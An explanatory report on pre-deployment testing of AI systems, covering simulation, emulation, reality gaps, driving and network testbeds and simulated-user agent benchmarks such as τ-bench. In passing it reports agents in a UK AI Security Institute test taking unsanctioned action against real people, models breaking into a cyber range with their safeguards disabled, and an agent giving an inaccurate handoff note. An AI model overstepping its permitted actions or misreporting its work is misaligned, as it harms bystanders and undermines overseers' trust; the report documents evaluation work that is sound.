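# Testing adaptive AI systems before deployment with simulation, emulation and multi-objective optimisation

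## What do simulation, emulation and multi-objective optimisation mean when an AI system is tested?

Developers usually test AI systems in artificial surroundings before the systems deal with real people, roads or networks. They test automated vehicles, robots, customer-service agents built on language models, and software that directs traffic through communication networks in this way. In a typical campaign, they run the system through thousands of made-up situations, look for failures, change some settings and start again. Their goals often conflict, since a safer system is often slower or more expensive. Someone must then decide whether to release the system, but it is hard to judge what the results show about the real world, because they all describe behaviour in surroundings that the developers built.

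A bank's customer-service agent might be a language model that is connected to the bank's records and can reissue cards. When a customer writes that she has lost her card, the agent checks her identity, cancels the card and orders a new one. This saves a real customer a phone call, but if the message came from a thief who also supplied a new postal address, the bank will mail the thief a working card.

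The *system under test* includes the language model, the instructions the bank wrote for it, the tools that look up accounts and order cards, and every setting that will ship with them. A *scenario* is one test case, made up of a starting situation, the other actors in it, and how they behave over time. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 235 studies, uses the word in the same way for a stretch of road, its weather and the vehicles and pedestrians on it. One of the bank's scenarios might be a customer who is abroad, holds two accounts, has forgotten the answer to her security question and is losing patience.

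*Simulation* means running the system against a model that computes how its surroundings would respond. The bank would have one program stand in for the card database and another, called a *simulated user*, play the customer. The simulated user is now usually a second language model. *Emulation* reproduces an interface closely enough for the real, unmodified software or hardware to run against it. An emulated card-ordering service would accept the same requests as the real one, return the same error codes and take as long to answer. Doolittle and Cubeddu (2026), in *Quantum Network Simulation and Emulation*, treat emulation as a special case of simulation. An emulator has to keep up with any real devices connected to it, whereas other simulators can run on their own virtual time.

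*Fidelity* is how accurately a test environment reproduces the properties of the real one that matter for a stated purpose. A database of invented names may be good enough for checking that the agent cancels the old card before ordering the new one, but useless for estimating how often two customers share a name and a birthday. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish fidelity from realism, which is a looser, more general resemblance. A simulated customer who makes convincing typing errors may seem real but give out her date of birth far more readily than an actual customer would. The *reality gap*, or sim-to-real gap, is the difference between what happens in the test environment and what happens in deployment. It can exist in one part of a test and not in another, because few tests are entirely artificial. For example, the bank's agent may be the real one, the database a copy, and the customer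 simulated.

An *objective* is one measured goal. The bank has at least four: the share of genuine customers who get their card, the rate at which cards go to the wrong person, the cost of a conversation, and the time it takes. An extra identity check stops some thieves but also drives away some honest customers. *Multi-objective optimisation* is the search for settings that do well on several objectives at once. It normally produces a shortlist of *Pareto-optimal* options. An option is Pareto-optimal if no other option does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The bank then decides how many honest customers it will inconvenience to prevent one theft. The scores behind the shortlist come from the test environment, so if the simulated thieves are too timid, the search will favour settings that are too lax.

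### Recordings and closed loops

The easiest way to test a new version of the agent is to use conversations the bank already has. Developers feed the customer's recorded messages to the new version one at a time and read its replies. This method, called *fixed replay*, works well for a single reply because nothing in the recording yet depends on what the new version did.

Replaying a recorded conversation with a new agent can go wrong by the second turn. Suppose the old agent asked for a date of birth and the new one asks for the last four digits of the card. The next message in the recording is still a date of birth, so it doesn't answer the new agent's question, and any failure after that is hard to interpret. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, faced this problem with recordings of real sessions in which people and agents had built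 web apps, games and other work together. Because a new agent may build something different, and the user's recorded comments may not apply to it, they extracted each person's goals, constraints and manner from the recording and gave them to a simulated user, which reacted to what the new agent had built.

That makes it a *closed-loop test*, in which the system's actions change what it observes next. Recorded driving footage, by contrast, follows the road the original car took, regardless of how the software under test would have steered. A steering error of a few centimetres per frame hardly registers, because the next frame shows the car back in the middle of its lane. In a closed loop, these errors add up and the car leaves the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues point to experiments in which offline (recorded) and online (closed-loop) tests of the same driving software identified different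 inputs as causes of failure.

The behaviour of an *adaptive system* depends on what it has encountered so far. Fixed replay is poorly suited to testing such a system because the system's actions also determine what it encounters next. Once a new version acts differently from the recorded one, the recording no longer shows what the new version would have encountered.

People use "adaptive" to mean at least three different things. Often they mean feedback within a task. If a customer fails one identity check, the card agent tries another, but it carries nothing over to the next customer. Closed-loop tests of ordinary length can capture this behaviour, but they cannot cover every possible conversation. If a simulated customer has ten plausible moves at each turn, an eight-turn conversation can run in 100 million ways.

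Others use "adaptive" to mean that a system learns or is updated after release. The agent may keep notes from past conversations, or the bank may retrain it every month. Schumann and Taramarcaz, in *Towards Systematic Testing of Complex Interacting Systems*, reserve the word for systems that adjust their own behaviour while running. Testers can examine a conventional program one job at a time because it returns to its initial state after each job. A system that learns from experience never does, so its whole history is one long input. Testers therefore need to try sequences of inputs, and no finite number of good sequences rules out a bad one. Schumann and Taramarcaz give the example of a Microsoft chatbot that became steadily more racist after release because it adapted to what users typed. They propose testing possible futures in order of likelihood, most likely first, starting from a situation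 calibrated on real data. This is a sensible way to use limited testing resources, but they call the approach a heuristic, and their own software still evaluated each state in isolation.

In the third usage, the system's surroundings change. Thieves who notice that the agent accepts a postcode as proof of identity will come back with more postcodes, so the failure rate would rise even if the bank left its software unchanged. A simulated user that reacts within one conversation does not reproduce this, because the change happens over weeks and across different people.

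### Why live testing is not enough

The alternative is to test the system in the real world. To find out whether thieves can trick the card agent, testers would have to let them try on real accounts. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that live testing on the road exposes other road users to the failures that testers hope to find. It is also expensive, and a change to the software can mean gathering the evidence again.

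Rarity is the deeper trouble. Say the bank wants fewer than 1 in 100,000 card requests to end with a card in the wrong hands. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the bank needs so many clean trials that a system failing at rate p would have had only a 5% chance of producing them:

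(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, the bank needs about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is familiar in medicine, where it is usually used in reverse, to estimate how common a side effect might still be if none of n patients suffered it. The rate could be as high as 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975, while *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends to every surgeon the version that the Canadian statistician Hanley published in 1983.

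Even a good system can fail this test. An agent that fails once in a million requests, ten times better than the bank demands, still has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. If the bank plans to allow one failure, it needs about 474,000 trials to make the same claim. These figures hold only if the trials are independent and come from the same mix of requests as the real service, and the system stays the same throughout. Thousands of near-copies of one scenario add little evidence, and if the bank retrains the agent halfway through, only half the trials test the new version.

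*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to cars. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A fleet that had any deaths would have to drive further. To measure the death rate of a fleet about as safe as human drivers to within 20%, testers would have to observe some 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough. Live testing is therefore impractical as the only evidence about rare events, but it can still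 establish a lot about frequent ones.

The distance no longer looks unrealistic. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. This is strong evidence about the service so far, but it differs from Kalra and Paddock's test because it counts deaths and serious injuries together. It also couldn't inform the original release, because it comes from taxis already in service. Waymo uses a separate safety review to decide whether a new version is ready before release.

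Simulation avoids much of this. Nobody gets hurt, a thousand copies can run in parallel, and testers can create rare situations on demand. But 300,000 simulated trials without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate only in the simulator. Applying that bound to deployment requires a further argument that the simulator matches real conditions closely enough.

### Three uses of a test environment

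The amount and kind of fidelity the environment needs depend on whether developers are using it to train the system, choose between versions, or estimate how often the chosen version will fail. People often use one simulator for all three, which is understandable but risky.

In training, the system learns from whatever the simulator produces, including its mistakes. Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, describe how this carries the reality gap into the trained system. If simulated customers never lie about their address, the agent may learn that checking addresses is unnecessary. Yet training does not need a faithful copy of the world. A common technique, domain randomisation, varies the simulator's settings widely so that the system learns to cope with many possible worlds. Half of a bank's training conversations could involve thieves, even if few real ones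 do. *Leveraging User Simulation to Develop and Evaluate Conversational Information Access Agents* (2023) also separates training from evaluation, for systems that help people find information. Evaluation needs simulated users as close to real ones as possible, whereas training serves to improve the agent and has its own requirements. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (2024) defines separate mathematical objectives for the two uses.

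To help choose between versions of a system, a simulator only has to rank them correctly. If simulated customers are satisfied ten percentage points too often with both versions, the better one still scores higher. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) identifies sensitivity, the ability to tell two systems apart, as the most helpful property. However, the errors must affect both versions equally. Simulated customers who tolerate long answers more than real customers do will favour the wordier version. A correct ranking also does not show that the simulated users behave like people. When Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions, the one that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one whose users most resembled the real users.

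Estimating the failure rate is the most demanding of the three, because the absolute numbers have to be right. The simulator must reproduce how each kind of customer behaves, and the developers must also know how common each kind is. Suppose the card agent is fooled by one in ten thieves and makes no other mistakes. If one request in 1,000 comes from a thief, its failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If one in 100 does, the rate is 1 in 1,000. If the developers assume the wrong share of thieves, their estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten even when the simulator imitates every thief perfectly.

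### False confidence and false alarms

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish two ways in which the reality gap can make a test result wrong. A simulator that is easier than reality creates *false confidence*. For example, the agent passes because simulated thieves give up after one refusal, but real thieves then try forty times. If a system passes in this way and then fails the same requirement in deployment, the pass is a *false clearance*. The opposite error is a *false alarm*, a test failure that would not occur in reality. For example, the language model playing an honest customer may give two different birth dates. The agent rightly refuses the card, but the test records that it turned away a genuine customer.

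False alarms waste engineers' time and can also make the real service less safe. An engineer who doesn't realise that a fault in the simulator caused the customer to be refused may loosen the identity check. False confidence is harder to catch, because few people investigate a test that passed, whereas a false alarm gives someone a reason to read the transcript.

There is little evidence about which flaws in a driving simulator change test verdicts. Of the 235 studies in the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 94% measure the gap between simulation and reality in some way or validate a remedy for it. Only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as the accuracy of the simulated sensors together with the behaviour of the car, and even those measures do not by themselves establish that a given discrepancy caused a given verdict. An engineer may know that the simulated rain looks wrong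 without knowing whether better rain would turn a pass into a fail.

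## What does emulation show that simulation leaves out?

Engineers can check whether a flaw in a simulator matters by replacing the modelled part with the real one and rerunning the test. If the outcome changes, the model left out something important. Carmakers do this in stages, starting with a fully simulated car and ending with a physical one. They name each stage after the part they connect in a feedback loop with a simulated road.

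| Stage | What is real | Errors that become visible | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing: even the driving logic is a model | Design flaws, such as a rule that brakes too late | Very little: runs are cheap and can go faster than real time |
| Software-in-the-loop | The driving software | Coding errors, modules that work badly together | Some speed, since the full software needs more computing |
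| Hardware-in-the-loop | The software and a physical part, such as the car's control computer | Missed deadlines, overloaded processors, faulty connections | Faster-than-real-time runs, and cheap parallel copies |
| Vehicle-in-the-loop | The whole car, or most of it | Slow brakes, loose steering, delays between command and movement | Scale, exact repeatability and a good deal of money |

Adding the first piece of hardware slows a test the most, because a physical brake takes as long to close as it would on the road. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes two forms of vehicle-in-the-loop testing. The car either drives over a real surface among virtual traffic or stays on a laboratory bench, which needs less space and gives more repeatable results. Miniature cars are a cheaper way to test with real hardware, according to *Simulation to Reality* (2025), a survey of vehicle testbeds. However, results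 from a miniature may not apply to a full-size car.

Beck, Huff and Chakraborty (2024), in *Diagnosing and Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Operational Safety*, compared tests using a real car with tests run entirely in simulation. They put a Toyota on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car's wheels turn while it stays in place, and connected it to Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, supplied the camera images. In the purely simulated tests, Openpilot controlled a car whose movements CARLA computed. In one test, the car accelerated to 30 mph and had to stop behind a stationary vehicle. Many of the 45 runs with the Toyota ended in a collision or a near miss. The simulated car responded much more sharply to Openpilot's commands, and its runs showed almost no sign of danger.

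A developer with only the simulated runs would have had little reason to worry. But part of the difference may come from a poor model of the car. Beck and colleagues gave CARLA's car roughly the Toyota's weight and steering ratio but left it with a Tesla's wheelbase. A better model might have revealed some of the danger without a dynamometer.

### Why the labels are not enough

The Toyota had no working camera or radar in these tests because the images went straight from CARLA into Openpilot. A dirty lens therefore could not have caused a failure, even though the testing was called "vehicle-in-the-loop". Beck and colleagues also use the term "model-in-the-loop" in an unusual way. They moved a virtual car along a recorded path and fed the resulting images to Openpilot's real vision software, without a closed loop.

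Lambertenghi and colleagues deal with this by describing a test in six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the car's estimate of its position, its physical movement, and the computer and software that drive it. Each part can be real or simulated. Steimle, Weber and Maurer (2021), in *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results*, add emulated parts as a third possibility. Their example is a car-shaped balloon, which is physical but may look different to a sensor from either a real car or a simulated one. They also point out that one software-in-the-loop bench may offer both a simple and a detailed model of how the car moves. The simple model may be good enough for one test and not for another, so a developer cannot judge whether to trust a result just from knowing that the test was software-in-the-loop.

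Less realistic tests can still help researchers choose which tests to run with a real car. Across nine combinations of weather, light and vehicle ahead, Beck and colleagues compared the fixed-path runs with the Toyota's. The more the vision software overestimated the distance to the stationary vehicle on the fixed path, the closer the Toyota came to hitting it (a correlation of −0.9). They then tried 333 positions of the sun on the fixed path, which would have taken far longer on the dynamometer. The distance estimates were especially bad when the sun was behind the car and to the right, probably because roadside pillars cast shadows across the scene. Those sun positions are an obvious choice for the next tests with a real car.

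### The same controllers in a simulator and on Linux

Computer networks allow a more detailed comparison, because researchers can run the real software over an artificial link. *Congestion control* is the software that decides how fast a computer sends data. Sending too fast makes queues in the network overflow and lose *packets*, the small units in which data travels, while sending too slowly wastes capacity. Satellites in low orbit make choosing a sending rate harder because they move at about 7.5 kilometres per second, so a user's terminal must keep switching from one to the next. A switch can delay or lose packets even when there is no congestion, and the controller may then slow down unnecessarily.

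Valentine, Mazilu and colleagues (2026), in *Emulation vs Simulation*, tested six controllers for such links in two environments. OMNeT++ is a simulator that computes a network's behaviour as a series of timed events, and the researchers had to write their own versions of all six controllers for it. Mininet is an emulator that creates a network of virtual computers on one physical machine. The virtual computers run real Linux networking code, and only the links between them are artificial. One controller, Cubic, treats lost packets as the main sign of congestion. Another, BBRv3, estimates the path's capacity and delay and tries to send at the rate the slowest link can carry. A third, Orca, learned to adjust Cubic's decisions by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning.

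BBRv3 relies on three mechanisms in Linux's version of TCP, the protocol that makes sure data arrives complete and in order:

- *Selective acknowledgement* (SACK) lets the receiver report exactly which packets have arrived, so that the sender can resend only the missing ones.
- *Pacing* spreads packets out over time instead of releasing them in bursts.
- *RACK*, short for recent acknowledgement, uses time to detect losses. If a later packet has arrived and an earlier one is still missing after a short wait, the sender assumes that the earlier one is lost. Older methods count repeated acknowledgements instead.

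OMNeT++ only partly supported the first mechanism and did not support the other two. To see how much this mattered, Valentine and colleagues added the mechanisms in steps and compared each version with Linux. The link began with a capacity of 100 megabits per second and a round-trip time (the time for a packet to arrive and its acknowledgement to return) of 50 milliseconds. Over the next 90 seconds, they doubled the capacity for 15 seconds, doubled the round-trip time for 25 seconds, and finally dropped 1% of packets at random for 15 seconds.

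With selective acknowledgement alone, the simulated BBRv3 could not control the timing of its packets, which is central to how BBR works. Adding pacing brought it closer to the Linux version until the random losses began. After that, the simulated sender differed in when it started to recover, which packets it resent and how quickly it rebuilt its estimate of the link. Adding RACK brought its *congestion window*, the limit on data sent but not yet acknowledged, closer to that of the Linux version. Without random loss in the test, the version without RACK would probably have seemed good enough. How much detail a simulator needs therefore depends on the test scenarios as well as the system being tested.

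Some differences remained even with all three mechanisms. Valentine and colleagues attribute them to details such as the timing of acknowledgements, the precision of timers and the way Linux rounds numbers. Small errors in these details can add up to a different sending rate. In a harder test, capacity and round-trip time changed every 15 seconds for five minutes. The researchers repeated it 50 times on Linux and replayed the same changes in the improved OMNeT++ simulator. The results still largely agreed, with and without random loss.

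When two transfers shared a link, most controllers divided the capacity about as evenly in simulation as in emulation, but Orca was much fairer in simulation when the transfers had different round-trip times. Orca reacted poorly to sudden changes in both environments, and its total speed and delay were similar in both.

The disagreement is weaker evidence about simulation than it seems, because the two Orcas were different controllers. Valentine and colleagues had retrained the simulated one with a different learning algorithm, and they think this probably caused the disagreement. They also note that Orca's training did not reward fairness. Two learned controllers can apparently match on what their training rewarded and differ on something it didn't, so a developer who compared only speed and delay would have thought these two were equivalent.

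### When the clock stops

OMNeT++ stops its clock while a learned controller computes its next action. A large, slow controller therefore loses no simulated time, and its information is never out of date when it acts. On a real link, packets keep arriving while the controller computes. Valentine and colleagues warn that a controller trained in the simulator would first encounter this delay after release.

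The standard CARLA driving test has the same flaw, since the simulated world pauses while the driving software computes. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) describes a version that includes the computing time. If the software needs 0.13 seconds and the simulator advances in steps of 0.05 seconds, the car keeps its previous steering and pedal commands for two steps. In this version, one driving model scored about 25% below its published result, while a lighter model's score hardly changed. A third model did worse because a few images took much longer to process than the average, so a test that used only its average time would have missed the problem.

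This was still a simulation, so a developer can sometimes include a known effect without emulation. But the computing times came from a server with eight powerful graphics cards. To learn how a particular car would perform, the developer would have to time the software on the computer it will ship with.

### Where emulation goes wrong

An emulator runs in real time, so it makes errors if its own timing is too coarse. *When Should I Use Network Emulation?* (Lochin, Pérennou and Dairaine, 2010) describes emulators whose timers could be no more precise than 10 milliseconds. On a link of 100 megabits per second, a full-size packet of 1,500 bytes takes 0.12 milliseconds to send, so more than 80 packets could be due for release between two ticks of such a timer. The emulator might then release them in a burst that the real link would never produce.

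*SimBricks* (Li, Li and Kaufmann, 2022) avoids this by running unmodified Linux on simulated processors in virtual time. In one experiment, its results were much closer to those of a physical network than were the results from ns-3, a standard network simulator, which left out delays inside the computers at each end. The method is slow because detailed processor simulators often run only hundreds or thousands of cycles per second, compared with billions on a real chip.

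Timing also varies between emulated runs. Linux handles each timed event slightly earlier or later depending on what else the machine is doing, and BBR reacts to the difference. OMNeT++ repeats a run exactly if it starts from the same random seed, whereas Valentine and colleagues had to run each emulated test many times and report the spread. Exact repetition makes faults easier to investigate, but it also reproduces any errors in the simulator's results.

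Measuring an emulated system can change its behaviour. A simulator can record any variable at the moment it changes without affecting the result, but on a real machine, recording takes processor time away from the system under test. In *Virtually the Same*, Crussell, Kroeger and colleagues (2019) found that their monitoring tools reduced the number of small requests a physical web server could handle by about 13%. If testers measure less often to limit this effect, they may miss short bursts.

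The emulator can have bugs too. Crussell and colleagues compared physical computers with virtual ones over a fast network, using web pages of one megabyte. The physical server handled 638 requests per second. A virtual server handled 590 with one type of virtual network card but only 144 with another, their software's default. Some connections froze for multiples of 13 seconds, which the researchers traced to what looked like a known fault in the card's driver. A tester could have wrongly blamed the web server. Benches with physical equipment need similar checks. *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists* (2025) describes a bench on which a person rides a stationary bicycle and an avatar copies the movements for the car's camera. The researchers counted video frames between the rider's arm signal and the avatar's to measure the delay the bench added.

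Finally, an emulator still runs software in a modelled environment. Satellite operators do not publish how they route traffic or schedule switches between satellites, so Valentine and colleagues had to make assumptions about both. The agreement between OMNeT++ and Mininet is good evidence that the improved simulator behaves like Linux, but not that either environment behaves like a commercial satellite network. Emulators of this kind also reproduce only one or a few paths at a time, so researchers still need simulation to study how users in distant regions share an entire constellation.

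### Sandboxes and a cyber range

The same distinction applies to software agents. Developers often test them in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer where the agent can run commands without affecting anything outside. If the sandbox runs a real operating system, the test is an emulation, and a mistyped command produces the same error as in deployment. If a language model generates the replies from the agent's tools, the test is a simulation. Suppose the bank's agent orders a card but leaves out the postcode. A copy of the real ordering software would reject the order, but a language model might generate a reply confirming it.

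Tests that use real components can also affect people and organisations outside the test. The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which agents had access to the open internet. Some of the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

AISI also builds *cyber ranges*, isolated networks on which it measures how well models can carry out attacks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional research company. The machines run real Windows software, so the range is emulation in the terms used here, although AISI calls the network simulated. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no deliberate weakness for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed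 run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several unusual conditions in the test. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature because it worked badly inside virtual machines, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or neglected old systems. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI had also disabled the models' own safeguards against misuse.

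Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate there were below 78%, the chance of such a streak would be less than 5%. However, all twelve runs attacked the same network under the same conditions, so they do not provide a success rate for companies in general. Active defenders might have stopped some of the attacks. But many real companies have old, badly maintained systems that are easier to break into, and AISI notes that a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. AISI could measure the effect of the setup error by correcting it and repeating the runs, and could then repeat them with a security team on duty to measure the effect of active defence.

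## How is a test environment built for a language-model agent, and do its simulated users behave like people?

Testing a customer-service agent requires someone or something to play the customer, as well as copies of the bank's software, because much of what the agent does depends on what the customer types. Much of the research on this uses *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of 165 tasks in which an agent works for an online shop or an airline.

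In one shop task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items from an order he has received. He would like a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. The test has six parts, and neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see all of them.

| Part | In this task | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Rossi's name, postcode and wishes, and which keyboard he will accept if his first choice is unavailable | The simulated user |
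| Database | 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, all invented | Nobody directly: the agent reads and changes it through tools |
| Tools | 15 functions, of which seven can change the database | The agent |
| Policy | The shop's rules, such as one exchange per order | The agent |
| Simulated user | GPT-4, which plays Rossi | The agent sees only its messages |
| Grader | A program that knows what the database should contain at the end | Neither |

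Only the simulated user has the details of what Rossi wants, and only the agent has the shop's stock information, so they have to talk. The task must also have exactly one correct outcome for the grader to check against. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguous instructions by running each shop task more than 40 times and examining the tasks with low success rates.

### One conversation, from first message to final check

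The simulated Rossi opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent, running on GPT-4o, asks for an email address. The customer would rather not share it and gives a name and postcode instead, which the agent uses to find the account. The customer describes the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the stock, says the exact model is unavailable and offers two others. The customer chooses the one without a backlight, as the task instructs. The agent lists the details, asks for confirmation and calls the exchange tool.

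The agent has just made the mistake that fails the test. Under the policy, it can make only one exchange per order, so it must first collect every item to be exchanged and remind the customer of this. The exchange tool also changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the customer brings up the thermostat, the agent finds the right one, gets approval and calls the tool again. The tool returns an error because only delivered orders qualify for an exchange. The agent then passes the case to a human, with a note that incorrectly gives the order's status as "delivered".

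The grader compares the final database with one in which a single exchange covers both items. The thermostat is missing, so the agent scores 0, with no partial credit for the keyboard. Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer something, such as the size of a refund. For these tasks, the grader also searches the agent's messages for that information, and the agent must pass both checks to score 1.

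The simulated customer mentioned only the keyboard, even though its instructions asked for everything "in one go", so one could blame the customer. Yao and colleagues reply that the agent has to cope, because real customers don't know a shop's rules either. That seems fair here, since the first message had mentioned more than one exchange.

Checking the database is fast and leaves little room for opinion, but it misses anything that doesn't change the data. An agent that makes the right exchange without asking for confirmation breaks the policy and still passes. Reading a record doesn't change it, so a bank agent could also pass after telling a thief a customer's address, unless the developers added a separate check.

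### Succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly on Monday may fail the same request on Tuesday, because language models choose their words partly at random. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced *pass^k*, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k repeated tries at a task. If it succeeds in c out of n recorded tries, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

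If an agent succeeds in six of eight tries at a task, its ordinary success rate, pass^1, is 75%. The estimated chance that it succeeds four times in a row, pass^4, is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 21%. Programming benchmarks often use a similar-looking measure, pass@k, which is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. Here pass@4 would be 100%, because only two of the eight tries failed, so any four must include a success. That measure suits a programmer who can throw away bad attempts, but not a bank's customer, who usually gets one attempt.

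GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at a task, was below 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, and a developer can discover this only by repeating each task. But pass^k is measured by repeating the same request from the same simulated customer, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail when a different person asks for the same thing.

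### Customers with tools of their own

In the original benchmark, customers can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telephone company whose customers also have to act. For example, a simulated customer without mobile data has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as reading the status bar and switching off airplane mode. The agent can see the company's records but cannot operate the phone, so it has to tell the customer what to do.

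They also changed how tasks are made, by combining small faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, code that fixes it and a check that the phone works again. The combinations produced 2,285 tasks, of which they used 114. A program can verify that each task has a solution.

Barres and colleagues also let agents operate the phone themselves, to separate the difficulty of the problem from the difficulty of explaining it. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower when it had to guide a customer, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower, a drop that a test with a passive customer would not have revealed.

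Reviewers also checked the conversations for mistakes by the simulated customers and found at least one in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of shop conversations and 16% of telephone conversations. Most did no harm, but in 13%, 12% and 6% of all conversations respectively, a mistake made the task impossible. Even a perfect agent would therefore score only about 87% on the airline tasks and, if the mistakes occurred at random, would succeed four times in a row only 57% of the time. Barres and colleagues attribute the lower rate in the telephone tasks to the phone, which limits what the customer can do and report.

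Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, also builds customer-service agents. In March 2026 it released τ³-bench, which corrected some older tasks and added voice conversations and a simulated bank. The bank closely resembles the card example. According to Sierra, it has 698 documents covering products and internal procedures, including identity checks and card replacement, and a task needs information from 18.6 of them on average. The voice version reuses 278 text tasks with the same database check, so developers can measure how much harder speech makes them.

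Other researchers have extended this family of tests. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) generates new tasks by sampling unfamiliar sequences of tool calls and having a model write customer requests that need them, at a cost of $725 for a full set. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) ask an AI system to build a customer-service agent from a company's messy records and interviews with a simulated client, then test the agent on simulated customers. The best of these AI developers, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference agent written by experts. The scores were low partly because the AI developers tested their agents on simulations they had written themselves, which contained the same misunderstandings as the agents. A human team that writes both the agent and its tests runs the same risk.

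### What answers when the agent calls a tool?

The bank could connect its agent to the real card-ordering software and fill the database with invented customers. The software would enforce every rule it enforces in service, including ones the testers have forgotten. But somebody has to install it, reset it after each test and make sure it doesn't send out real cards.

Most benchmarks instead use small programs written for the test, as τ-bench does. *T1-Bench* (2026) also combines working tools and fixed data with a simulated customer. These programs give repeatable results, but they reflect their authors' understanding of how the real software behaves. *MCP-Persona* (2026) tested how closely such programs matched 14 tools from Lark, a workplace app. It recreated the starting conditions of 50 real interactions, half of them failures, and compared the programs' replies with those of the real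 tools. Programs informed by observing the real tools scored roughly three times as high on similarity as a baseline that relied on the documentation alone.

An even simpler method is to script the replies, so that the test returns a fixed answer to each expected request. This is useful for simulating a particular fault, such as an order that times out. However, a script has no answer for an unexpected request and doesn't track what the agent has changed.

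A test environment has to keep track of what happened as well as what the agent was told, because the two can differ. Some of the software in Shi and colleagues' benchmark carries out a request and then times out, so the agent never gets a confirmation. If the bank's agent tries again, the customer receives two cards. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) and other recent projects replace the database with a model's record of events, but the environment still has to make this distinction. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) records the agent's action, its actual effect and the reply separately, then checks whether the agent finished the job, did it twice or gave a false account of it.

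The remaining option is to have a language model write the replies. Ruan and colleagues published an early example, ToolEmu, in 2023. Yao and colleagues describe it as using a language model in place of the tools to expose dangerous mistakes by agents. Despite its name, ToolEmu is simulation in the terms used here. It lets testers try an agent on tools that nobody has built or that would be dangerous to connect. However, ToolEmu's user gave only one instruction, at the start.

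Language models are prone to contradicting themselves, and a contradiction can reverse the grader's verdict. The second exchange in the Rossi conversation failed because the shop's code had changed the order's status. A model writing the tool's replies might have overlooked that change and approved the thermostat, and a grader relying on those replies would then have passed the agent despite its mistake. Contradictions can also count against a careful agent. If the tool confirms that a lost card is cancelled and later lists it as active, the agent will cancel it again, and the grader may penalise it for doing so.

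Later systems try to prevent this by giving the model a record to consult. *SynthTools* (2025) supplies stored information about the current state of the task, and *Gecko* (2026) keeps a summary of what earlier calls changed. *Gecko* also tested whether simulating the tools affected a language model's verdicts on whether agents had completed their tasks. The judge recognised 96.7% of successes with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, but 87.5% of failures in both cases. In that experiment, simulated tools therefore caused more false alarms without increasing the share of failures that the judge missed.

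The record can be wrong too. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, a language model updates the record after each step, and people who checked 50 of these updates found 92% correct. If these errors were independent, about a third of tasks with five updates would contain at least one error. Using a weaker model to keep the record raised the rate of invented tool output from 1.33% to 3.61%, because the tool's replies depend on the record. Leaving facts out of the starting situation also led the model to invent more.

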